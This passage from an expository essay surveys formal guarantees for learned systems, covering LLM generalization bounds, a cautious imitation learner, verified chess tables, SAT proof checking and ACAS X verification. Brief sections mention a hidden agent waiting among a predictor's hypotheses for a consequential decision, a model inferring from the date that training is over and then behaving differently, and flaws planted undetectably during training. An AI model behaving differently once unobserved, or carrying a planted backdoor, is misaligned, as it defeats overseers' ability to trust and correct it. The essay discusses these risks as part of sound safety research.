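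*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of a trained model. A student model generates many candidate training texts. A teacher model, which learns from real data, accepts one of them, using a rule that makes the accepted texts follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on the accepted text, and the process repeats. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the list of accepted candidates can rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a compressed copy of the student. Each entry takes very few bits when the two models nearly agree.

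This reduces the compressed size to about one bit per parameter, and less as models grow. Using one bit instead of three in the earlier calculation cuts the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. However, the description covers only the student, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier work, that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original.

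The newer bounds don't depend on the learning algorithm either. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which extends the method to models that learn from automatically checked answers, points out that any procedure can be used to choose the store. Testing a finished model on data held back from training also gives a better estimate of its error rate. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from such tests. Compression bounds are mainly useful for explaining why large models learn more than their training examples.

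### What a low error rate leaves out

These bounds apply only to new examples from the same source, so they don't cover distribution shift, such as MENACE's move from a perfect opponent to one that blundered. Bounds that count tokens are narrower still. They cover only the contexts in the training data, and most of what users type will be new to the model.

An average error can also hide rare disasters. A store that gives a catastrophic answer to one input in a million, and is otherwise perfect, has an error of 0.000001 and so meets a limit of 0.01. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would exclude it, but that requires 7 billion examples even for a 1,000-bit store. The formula for language models also requires a finite Δ, which sets a maximum on how bad one mistake can be.

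The most basic problem is that prediction error may not measure what matters for safety. A model scores well for accurately predicting the next word of a scam email. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) found looser guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA models than for the originals, because training for dialogue made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant.

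The same argument would apply if a developer replaced prediction error with the rate of harmful answers, but someone would have to label the answers correctly. Language models increasingly do this labelling. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives bounds on how often these models disagree with a set of trusted labels, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those labels.

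### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a guarantee aimed at rare, serious mistakes. Their system learns to imitate a person, the *demonstrator*, in a world that never restarts, so one mistake can have permanent effects. It goes on learning for as long as it runs:

1. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and gives each one a prior weight. The list can be infinite.
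2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability.
3. The learner ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a top set. A hypothesis belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
4. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
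5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The learner uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose a learner that imitates a driver has two hypotheses in its top set:

| | Brake | Swerve | Ask the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 10% | |
| Second hypothesis | 20% | 80% | |
| What the learner does | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If the true hypothesis is in the top set, the learner can't choose an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A hypothesis that predicts perfectly for years and then favors a terrible action can't make the learner take it, because the true hypothesis limits that action's probability. This directly answers the worry that an agent might hide among a predictor's hypotheses and wait for an important decision.

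When the learner asks for help, the demonstrator may also take the action. If the learner asks with probability θ, the action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. For a driver who swerves 1% of the time and a learner that asks half the time, the total is at most 1.5%. These small excesses could build up over many steps, so the proof has to show that asking becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that

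expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The sum is finite, so the learner must ask less and less. They also prove that the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Their final theorem combines these results: if an event is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge. The theorem puts no ceiling on how bad the event can be, unlike earlier results on imitation.

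One experiment tested the learner on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients who quit if the recommendations seem wrong. The learner began with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, most of which needed no recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit.

The formulas guarantee much less than this. With equal prior weights, the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the top set is tiny, at most about 5 in a billion. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum for this run can't exceed 32,768. The final theorem is just as loose, because it gives a limit below 100% only for events that would have a probability of less than about exp(−6 × 10¹⁹) with the employee in charge. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate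 and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which would usually raise the weight of the true hypothesis.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The true hypothesis must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues accept is unrealistic in many settings. The designer has to set α well below the true hypothesis's prior weight without knowing that weight. The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The demonstrator must also be worth imitating, since the learner will copy the demonstrator's frequent mistakes.

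This guarantee doesn't apply to a neural network trained by gradient descent, because training adjusts a single set of weights and keeps no other hypotheses that could block a bad action. Even if some setting of the weights would imitate the person perfectly, training might settle on a different one.

Developers could train several networks from different random starts and ask a person whenever the networks disagree. But networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake, and no theorem guarantees that at least one of them is right.

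A more ambitious proposal is to train a network on a huge number of artificial worlds, with positive reward for good predictions, negative reward for bad ones, and zero for asking instead of predicting. If the real world resembles another draw from the same collection, a network that almost never errs in the artificial worlds should rarely err in the real one. Critics doubt that such a network could match systems trained on real data. They also argue that any system with access to real text could infer, perhaps from the date, that training was over and then behave differently. The proposal's defender replied that this is an objection to the assumption that the real world is among the possibilities considered in training, and that Cohen and colleagues need a similar assumption. That reply is fair, but it leaves the assumption unsupported for both methods.

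### Proofs about the code

A theorem about a learning algorithm applies to its mathematical description, but the program that implements it may contain bugs. These bugs are easy to miss in machine learning. For example, if one term in a gradient has the wrong sign, training may still reduce the error, but by less than it should.

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) describes Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers used Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof. They proved that the gradients Certigrad computes from random samples equal, on average, the true gradients of the error it is meant to reduce. Compared with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library, Certigrad reduced the error at the same rate and took only 7% longer for each pass through the data. The developers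 had removed all the bugs early on, but they couldn't be certain until they had corrected their axioms and filled the gaps in the proof.

If the implementation is correct, S is what the stated algorithm A produces from D and r, apart from rounding errors. Any property that A guarantees for all data therefore holds for S, as with MENACE's legal moves, and designers have proved that some other learning rules preserve a chosen property. But gradient descent has no known invariant that rules out dangerous behaviour, and a bug-free implementation of it will learn harmful patterns from its data as accurately as useful ones. Knowing that the implementation is correct is therefore very little evidence about whether S is safe.

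Other researchers have used Lean to check statistical learning theory itself. The proof for a finite H is a few lines long, but many models have infinitely many possible stores, at least in theory. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) deals with bounds that replace ln|H| with a measure of how well the stores in H can match labels chosen by coin flips. If they can match any random labels, a good score on the training data is no evidence that the algorithm has learned anything general. The paper also covers Dudley's entropy integral, which gives an upper bound on this measure by counting how many stores it takes to approximate all the others at each level of precision. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises more of the underlying theory of how far sample averages can differ from true averages.

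A machine-checked proof removes almost all doubt about the inequality. But the inequality assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the source that will supply future inputs, and Lean can't check whether a company's data meet that condition.

### Proving where a store came from

Applying any of these theorems to a particular store of learned knowledge requires evidence of how that store was produced. This evidence is especially important because cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that is infeasible to find in the finished model.

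A checker can verify provenance by repeating the training, but this takes as much computation as the original run and requires the same data. Replaying only parts of the training takes less. The trainer saves copies of the store along the way, and the checker reruns some of the stretches between them. If the trainer tampered with one stretch in a thousand and the checker reruns 50 at random, the chance of catching it is only 5%. Reruns of untampered stretches may also differ slightly from the original, because processors don't always add numbers in the same order. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes replay among the methods that need little computation and give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Secure hardware that certifies its own calculations is fast, but the checker has to trust the chip's maker.

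A *zero-knowledge proof* can give much stronger evidence without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that prevent anyone from changing the data or the starting store later. The trainer then writes each training step as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The checker can verify the proof without redoing the arithmetic. In *sumcheck*, a common method, the checker tests a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds of random challenges. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false claim almost never passes.

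These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Many current systems, including the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), prove only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model unchanged. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the computing resources needed to prove the full training of a large language model prohibitive. They cite the resources used by Kaizen, an earlier system that proves the training of an image network. The figures for these systems come from different hardware and settings, so they can be compared only roughly.

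| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | Language model of unreported size | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* |
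| A finished model's score on chosen texts (main operations only) | Language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

At the speeds in the third row, proving 10,000 fine-tuning steps one after another would take two to four days. A laptop can then check the final proof, a file of about 4 megabytes, in under a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues estimate that the proofs in the second row take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. If the same ratio applied to three months of pre-training, the proof would take 250 years on the same hardware. The real ratio could well be higher, because pre-training changes every weight.

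Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves what score those weights achieve on them. The trainer therefore can't swap in a different model or adjust the weights to suit the texts. This makes an output test much harder to cheat, but it provides no evidence about how the trainer produced the weights.

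Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show that the data were harmless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that partly addresses this. The trainer commits to the data and the weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data, such as whether the data include a particular document, but they still have to know what to ask.

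Proofs of fine-tuning leave another gap, because they take the base model as given. A flaw that someone planted during pre-training could remain even if every fine-tuning step had a valid proof.

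## Proofs for chess tables, logic solvers and adaptive plans

A proof of provenance shows how a store came about, but not that its contents are correct. For a few older kinds of system, people can also prove that the contents are correct, because they can state exactly what a correct entry is. The chess endgame is the best-studied example.

### Building a table backwards from checkmate

An *endgame table* covers every position with a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, and gives the number of moves the stronger side needs to force checkmate. A program that picks its moves from the table plays these endings perfectly. Nobody writes the entries, and no program learns them from games. A short program works them out from the laws of chess by *retrograde analysis*, which runs backwards from the end of the game:

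1. Find every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Find every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a position already found.
3. Find every position with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position already found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new. White can't force a win from any position that is left.

The table below follows one line of positions for king and rook against king. The White king stands on b6 throughout.

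| Found in | To move | Black king | White rook | Why White wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Black | a8 | c8 | Black is in checkmate |
| Step 2 | White | a8 | c1 | The rook goes to c8 and gives checkmate |
| Step 3 | Black | b8 | c1 | Black's only legal move is to a8 |
| Step 2 again | White | b8 | c2 | The rook goes to c1, and Black has to play to a8 |

If the rook were on h1 instead of c1, the third position would not qualify yet, because Black could also move to c8, where White has no immediate checkmate. The program would find this position in a later round.

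A program that followed step 3 literally would record some stalemates as wins for White. If the Black king is on a8, the rook is protected on b7 and it is Black's turn, Black has no legal move but isn't in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. The position still meets the condition that "every legal move leads to a position already found", because there are no legal moves.

### Tables that come with a proof

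Joe Hurd, in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005), ruled out mistakes of this kind by building the tables inside HOL4, a proof assistant. He first translated the laws of chess, without pawns or castling, into formal logic. This took about 60 definitions, according to Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*. The definitions stay close to the official rules, so a chess player who reads logic can compare the two. For example, a rook attacks any other square in the same file or rank, as long as nothing stands in between. Hurd also had to state things that players take for granted, such as that all the pieces are on the board. Without that condition, the definitions would have described chess on an infinite board.

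Proving each table entry separately in HOL4 was impractical because four-piece endgames can have tens of millions of winning positions, so Hurd proved whole sets of positions at once. He wrote each position as a string of bits, six for each piece, and represented each set by a *binary decision diagram*, a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits that merges any repeated parts. HOL4 started from the checkmates and worked backward, as in the table's construction, using each set to prove that the next one contained exactly the right positions.

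This produced tables, proved correct, for all pawnless endings with up to four pieces. They contain about 250 million winning positions, counting both sides' turns, and took just over five hours to produce on an ordinary computer of the time. One theorem is that a king and rook can always force checkmate within 16 moves, if they can force it at all. Hurd also proved that one position needs all 16.

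The proof assistant also exposed a gap that is easy to miss. With king, queen and rook against king, and White to move, the sets of winning positions stop growing after six rounds. That alone does not prove that six moves are always enough, because Black may be able to capture the queen. The remaining ending can take 16 moves, so a position could in theory join the winning set much later. To complete the proof in HOL4, Hurd had to extend the construction to 16 rounds and prove that rounds 7 to 16 added no new positions.

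Anyone who relies on these tables still has to trust the definitions of chess, the software that handles the diagrams, and the core of HOL4 (typically a few hundred lines of code in such systems). That is far less to trust than 250 million entries. The tables also agree with those that other programmers had made by ordinary means.

Hurd's diagrams compress larger endings too poorly for the method to go beyond four pieces. He and Haworth thought it more promising to prove the generating program correct once and for all, but too much work for anything less than critical infrastructure. (They left it to their readers to think of a safety-critical use for an endgame table.)

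*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023) describes a generator with such a proof, for any suitable game with finitely many positions. Most of the work was proving an invariant, which is that the table is correct as far as it goes, both at the start and after each round of retrograde analysis. The finished table therefore has the correct result for every position, including draws. The proof assumes that the standard software for storing and looking up entries works properly. The author tried the generator on an old Roman game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. For chess, this version would probably not get beyond four pieces either.

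Chess programs also fill a store as they search, saving the values of positions in case those positions come up again. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) studied two practical versions of this search. They required that some explicit expansion of the game tree justify each value the search returns. They proved that one version meets this criterion and found a counterexample for the other. People had used such algorithms for decades, and testing alone rarely exposes their subtler errors.

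### Mistakes in tables without a proof

The tables people use are much larger than the proved ones. The chess site Lichess has described a partial table for eight pieces. To generate the table for an eight-piece ending, a program needs the tables for every seven-piece ending that a capture can lead to and every eight-piece ending that a promotion can lead to. A mistake in a small table can therefore spread to larger ones.

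This happened with a generator called FEG. In endings where the longest forced win takes a single move, it failed to record the positions in which one side is already in checkmate. The bug is named after one of these endings, king and two knights against king (KNNK). According to Hurd and Haworth, it affected 7 four-piece tables and 35 five-piece tables, and then many six-piece tables, before a researcher using FEG spotted it. Random spot checks would probably have missed it, because only about one position in 57,000 with Black to move is checkmate in Hurd's proved table for KNNK.

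Eugene Nalimov, who made the most widely used tables of the time, ran a separate check on each table after generating it. The check caught some faulty tables, but it shared 80% of its code with the generator, so a mistake in the shared code could have affected both. Nalimov's tables also agreed with an independent set by Christoph Wirth on the number of *mutual zugzwangs*, positions in which neither side wants to be the one to move. This is better evidence, but it doesn't confirm the lengths of wins. Wirth's software sometimes gave a length half a move too long because it assumed that the winning side always makes the captures that end a phase of play. Counting zugzwangs doesn't reveal this error, because the count depends only on who wins.

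Many of the mistakes that Hurd and Haworth list arise outside the rules of chess and the method of construction. A team that built similar tables for checkers ran into compiler bugs and faults in processors, memory and disks. When they compared their tables with an independent set, they found errors in both. A program can also misread a correct table. The checkers program KingsRow lost a drawn game and any chance of the title at a world championship because it misread its table files. A chess program can mistake a table that counts moves to the next capture or pawn move for one that counts moves to checkmate, and then fail to capture an undefended piece. These are failures of the inference procedure, which a proof about the store doesn't cover. Hurd and Haworth recommend that each file should come with an exact definition of its entries and a certificate of provenance.

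As recently as May 2026, the pseudonymous programmer syzygy reported a bug in a long-established generator, in *endgame table generation*. The generator stored the wrong code for positions with both an immediate checkmate and a winning pawn move. The programmer says this can't make the tables incorrect, since somebody would otherwise have noticed sooner. That is probably true, but with a proof nobody would need to infer it from how long the bug went unnoticed.

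A finished table can be checked without knowing anything about the program that made it. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) describes a backward procedure that takes a table of White's moves and verifies that they always win. A table of move counts can be checked by comparing each entry with the entries one move away. If White needs five moves, some White move must lead to a position where four more are enough, and none may lead to a faster win. A program that does this for every entry can be much simpler than a fast generator, but it has to follow captures into the smaller tables or it will miss errors that came from them.

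### Learned clauses and a small checker

A *SAT solver* is a program that works out whether a set of conditions on yes-or-no facts can all be met at once. Engineers use them to look for faults in chip designs, and mathematicians use them for problems with too many cases to work through by hand. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, a modern solver works out which facts caused it and stores a new condition, called a *learned clause*, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

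Take a work rota with three rules:

- If Ann works, Ben works.
- If Ben and Cara both work, Dev works.
- Ben, Cara and Dev can't all work on the same day.

The solver guesses that Ann works, so Ben has to work as well. It then guesses that Cara works. Now the second rule requires Dev to work and the third forbids it. The solver traces the contradiction back to Ben and Cara and stores the clause "Ben and Cara can't both work". Ann isn't in the clause, so the clause also saves time on days when she is off.

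The checker tests the clause by assuming the opposite and applying the rules. If Ben and Cara both work, the rules require Dev to work and also forbid it, so the clause must be true. This check takes no guessing and doesn't depend on how the solver came up with the clause. If a bug had made the solver store "Ben and Dev can't both work" instead, the checker would assume that both work and derive from the third rule that Cara is off. It would find no contradiction, so it would reject the clause.

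A solver may learn millions of clauses, and many of them depend on earlier ones, so the checker goes through them in order. If the last step is an outright contradiction, the original conditions can't all be true. If the solver finds a solution instead, the checker only has to try it out. Nobody needs to trust the solver itself, which is just as well, because its methods for choosing guesses and throwing away old clauses are complicated. (Some solvers also add clauses that don't follow from the conditions but can't turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. Checkers have a separate test for those.)

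Marijn Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2018) shows how large a checkable proof can be. The problem is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that no two numbers of one colour add up to a number of the same colour. Heule showed that this is possible up to n = 160 and impossible from 161 on. The proof of impossibility takes up two petabytes, about a thousand times as much as a trillion neural network weights at 16 bits each, but a formally verified checker confirmed all of it. A store can therefore be reliable even when it is far too big for anyone to read. However, the checker can't confirm that the conditions given to the solver describe the intended problem.

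### Two rovers and a lander

Endgame tables and learned clauses stay true because the rules behind them don't change. A robot may have to change its plans when conditions change, and no set of rules determines the right plan. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) asked how such a robot could learn and still be guaranteed to behave in certain ways. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human, which the title refers to, is too vague to verify, so Gordon used exact properties such as "never delete a user's file".

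Her main example is a mission to another planet. A far rover collects samples and takes them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander can receive samples, transmit data to Earth or pause. Each of the three has a plan in the form of a *finite-state machine*, which lists a few states, the actions allowed in each, and the state that comes next. The next state can depend on what the other machines do. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 12 combinations of states.

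Gordon considers two kinds of property. An *invariance* property requires that something never happen; here, the intermediary must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. A *response* property requires that whenever one thing happens, another eventually follows; here, if the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. A *model checker*, a program that explores every combination of states the machines can reach, confirmed that the original plans have both properties. Although the diagrams are small, Gordon doubts that most readers could tell this from them.

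The machines learn by making small changes to a plan. Gordon proved which kinds of change always preserve a property that held before. The results depend on whether the machines all follow one joint plan or each learn their own.

| Change | Invariance, one plan | Response, one plan | Either kind, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a transition | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
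| Redirect an action to a state that was already one step away, or back to the current state | Preserved | May fail | May fail |
| Redirect an action to a state that was not one step away | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Allow a new action or add a transition | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The proof for removals is short. A plan allows certain endless sequences of actions, and it has a property if all those sequences have it. Removing something from the plan can only remove sequences, so those that remain still have the property. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can therefore drop "transmit" from its plan without a new check. However, a plan that gets stuck allows no endless sequences, so it also counts as having every property. Gordon notes that the learner has to check separately that its new plan isn't useless.

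Redirecting an action within one plan can break a response property, such as the requirement that action *d* must eventually follow action *a*. In the original plan, action *b* leads to a second state, *a* leads from there to a third, and *d* always comes later. Learning then redirects *a* so that the plan stays in the second state. The plan now allows *b* followed by *a* repeated forever, so *d* may never happen. Invariance properties still hold after this change because it doesn't make any new action possible.

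When the machines have separate plans, even invariance can fail. Suppose the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits, all in the same step. Under the original plans, the intermediary then gets ready to deliver and the lander gets ready to receive. Suppose the lander instead learns to stay in its transmitting state. This change is harmless within the lander's own plan, but the intermediary will deliver at the next step whatever happens, and the lander may still be transmitting. The invariance property forbids the intermediary from delivering while the lander is transmitting.

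### Checking again after each change

When no theorem guarantees that a change is safe, the machines have to recheck their plans, possibly during an emergency. Gordon therefore designed checks that cover only the parts of a plan that the change could affect.

Gordon's most striking result concerns response properties when the machines share one plan and learning allows a new action on an existing transition. The fast check examines only that transition. It rejects any new action that would require a response. If all the actions already on the transition counted as responses, the new action must be one too. Gordon tested this on random plans for three machines with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 combinations. A full check took 48 minutes on average and the fast one about six millionths of a second, making it nearly half a billion times faster.

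This comparison somewhat overstates the fast check's advantage. The full check was so slow partly because it found every violation, more than 12,000 on average, while the fast check only approves or rejects. In other trials with plans of the same size, where learning happened to cause no violations, a full check took 0.77 seconds, which would make the fast check about 130,000 times faster.

The fast check never approves an unsafe change, but a third of its verdicts were false alarms in trials with 25 states, and half were false alarms in trials with 45 states. Gordon argues that this hardly matters, because a machine can try many other changes in less time than one full check takes.

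This check doesn't work when each machine has its own plan. Gordon's more general method still saved time in that case, cutting verification of a response property from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds and of an invariance property from 0.4 to about 0.002 seconds. None of her methods can handle probabilities or deadlines, so "the lander eventually receives" would be true even if it took ten years.

### When a proof can cover a store nobody reads

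In all these cases, someone can be sure that a large or changing store has a property without reading the store, for one of three reasons. Every entry may follow from written rules, as in an endgame table. Every change the algorithm is allowed to make may preserve the property, as when a rover only drops actions or when the matchbox machine MENACE adds and removes beads. Or each new store may be easy to check, in which case the way the learning algorithm works hardly matters. Learned clauses follow from rules and are also easy to check, which is why SAT solvers can be trustworthy despite being so complicated.

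Knowledge that a system picks up from observations doesn't follow from written rules. Suppose a program sees the rotas for 200 past days but not the three rules behind them, and Ben and Cara didn't work together on any of those days. The program might well store "Ben and Cara can't both work", the same clause the solver learned. The solver's clause must be true as long as the rules hold, but the pattern in the rotas could be due to a rule, to Cara covering Ben's days off, or to chance.

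A checker could quickly confirm that the clause fits all 200 days, but not that it will hold tomorrow. At best, it can offer a probability. If the days are independent draws from a source that never changes, and Ben and Cara work together on 1.5% of days, there is about a 5% chance that they never work together in 200 days. That calculation may no longer apply if the source changes, for example when a new manager takes over.

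People invented chess and wrote down its rules, so those rules determine whether a chess table is right or wrong. Most of what a language model or an image classifier learns can't be proved this way, because there are no rules from which anyone could derive that tires are usually black or what a pedestrian looks like in the rain. More photographs make such knowledge more reliable, but they can't prove it.

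People can still prove some properties of a system that learns from observations, as long as those properties don't depend on whether what it learned is true. For example, they can prove that MENACE makes only legal moves. Gradient descent has no comparable invariant that would rule out dangerous behaviour, so people must check each new set of a neural network's weights. That is practical only if someone can state the property exactly and prove it for a network of that size.

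## Proofs for collision-avoidance tables and neural networks

Aircraft collision avoidance nearly meets both conditions. Engineers have an exact definition of a near collision, and for one version of the task they have built a huge table and a set of neural networks small enough to prove properties of.

Large passenger aircraft have long had to carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. People wrote its rules by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes them as very complex, with many special cases to allow for sensor noise and differences between pilots. They still didn't cover every situation. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead obeyed an air traffic controller who told them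 to descend, TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided.

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, which has versions for airliners (Xa), large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr).

### Filling the table from a model

The designers of ACAS X write down a model of how aircraft are likely to move after each possible advisory, and a list of costs. A near collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one, because needless alarms disrupt flights. A method called *dynamic programming* then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet, much as a chess program builds an endgame table backwards from checkmate:

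1. Divide the possible situations into a grid. At the moment of meeting, give a high cost to the squares where the aircraft collide and no cost to the others.
2. Go back one time step. For each square and each advisory, use the model to find the chance of reaching each of the next squares. Average their costs and add the cost of the advisory.
3. Record the advisory with the lowest total, and use that total as the cost of the square.
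4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the time step before, until the grid is full.

The table below shows two steps worked through with invented numbers. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 1 for an advisory. Without an advisory, the aircraft keeps its height relative to the other aircraft 60% of the time, drifts up one level 20% of the time, and drifts down one level 20% of the time. With "Climb", it goes up one level 80% of the time, goes up two levels 10% of the time, and stays at the same level 10% of the time. "Descend" has the same probabilities, but for moving down.

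| Time to meeting | Height relative to the other aircraft | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Same | 60 | 11 | 11 | Either turn away |
| 1 step | One level above | 20 | 1 | 81 | Climb |
| 1 step | Two levels above | 0 | 1 | 11 | No advisory |
| 2 steps | Same | 7.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Either turn away |
| 2 steps | One level above | 2.8 | 1.1 | 10.0 | Climb |
| 2 steps | Two levels above | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | No advisory |

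For example, climbing from the same height two steps before the meeting has a cost of 1 for the advisory, plus 80% of 1, 10% of 0 and 10% of 11, or 2.9 in total. The method calculates each row from only the rows one step later, so it never has to list whole flight paths. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the real problem has more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, yet an early version with up to 10 million states took ten minutes on a desktop computer and filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the situation from its sensors once a second and looks up what to do.

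A calculation from the model fills every entry in the ACAS X table, and no program learns the entries from flight records. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, is therefore misleading about the table when it says that these systems use machine learning. Researchers have used recorded radar data in simulations to test the system, but data can affect the entries only through the numbers that people put into the model.

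Anyone with the model and the costs can therefore easily check where the table came from by recomputing it and comparing the results. But unlike the rules of chess, which are exact, a model of how pilots behave is an estimate, so a correct calculation can still produce bad advice if real pilots behave differently.

### Checking 648 billion situations

Two aircraft have a *near mid-air collision* if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can prevent every one, because the aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre in time. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore asked when a given advisory is certain to prevent one. They assumed that neither aircraft turns, that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and rate of climb, and that the pilot starts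 to follow the advisory within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who reacts at once, accelerating upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, reaches that rate in about 3 seconds and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the other aircraft is still more than 500 feet away horizontally by then. If the two are closing at 800 feet per second, they must be more than about 4,940 feet apart when the pilot starts to climb, and a harder climb only increases their separation.

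Jeannin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general formula for the *safe region* of each advisory. They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no near collision can happen as long as every advisory satisfies the formula. The table doesn't appear in the theorem, so the theorem will still apply when the designers change the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem and reuses its proof for a rewritten form of the formula.

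In the second part of the work, they compared the formula with the table. The version they examined stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of distance, height, speed, direction and previous advisory. The theorem already covers everything that could happen after an advisory, so a computer only has to do some arithmetic for each combination.

They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advisory did not satisfy the formula but another would have. With a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, there were 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3% of the total. With a pilot who reacts at once, there were slightly more, 2.4%. The remaining combinations include situations in which no advisory satisfies the formula, so not all of them are safe.

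In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an aircraft that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. The two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If the pilot did nothing, they would pass with about 1,000 feet between them vertically. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who follows this advice levels off into the path of the other aircraft, and they pass within 67 feet vertically. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began improving.

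Most counterexamples were less alarming, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a second formula, under which an advisory also counts as safe if a later one can correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on how they assumed the pilot would react. They also repeated the stricter check on about 196 billion combinations in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and again found about 15 billion counterexamples. That is nearly 8% of the combinations checked, so the 2.3% in the earlier paper may make the table look better than it is.

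Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem, but they call their comparison with the table a thorough test, not a verification. They checked only the stored points, and ACAS X interpolates between them. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, "climb" and "descend" both score 5, so the system chooses "level off", which wasn't the best advisory at either point. They also assumed perfect sensors and left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground.

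The assumption of straight flight is another weakness. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) addresses it by treating an encounter as a game in which the two aircraft decide independently.

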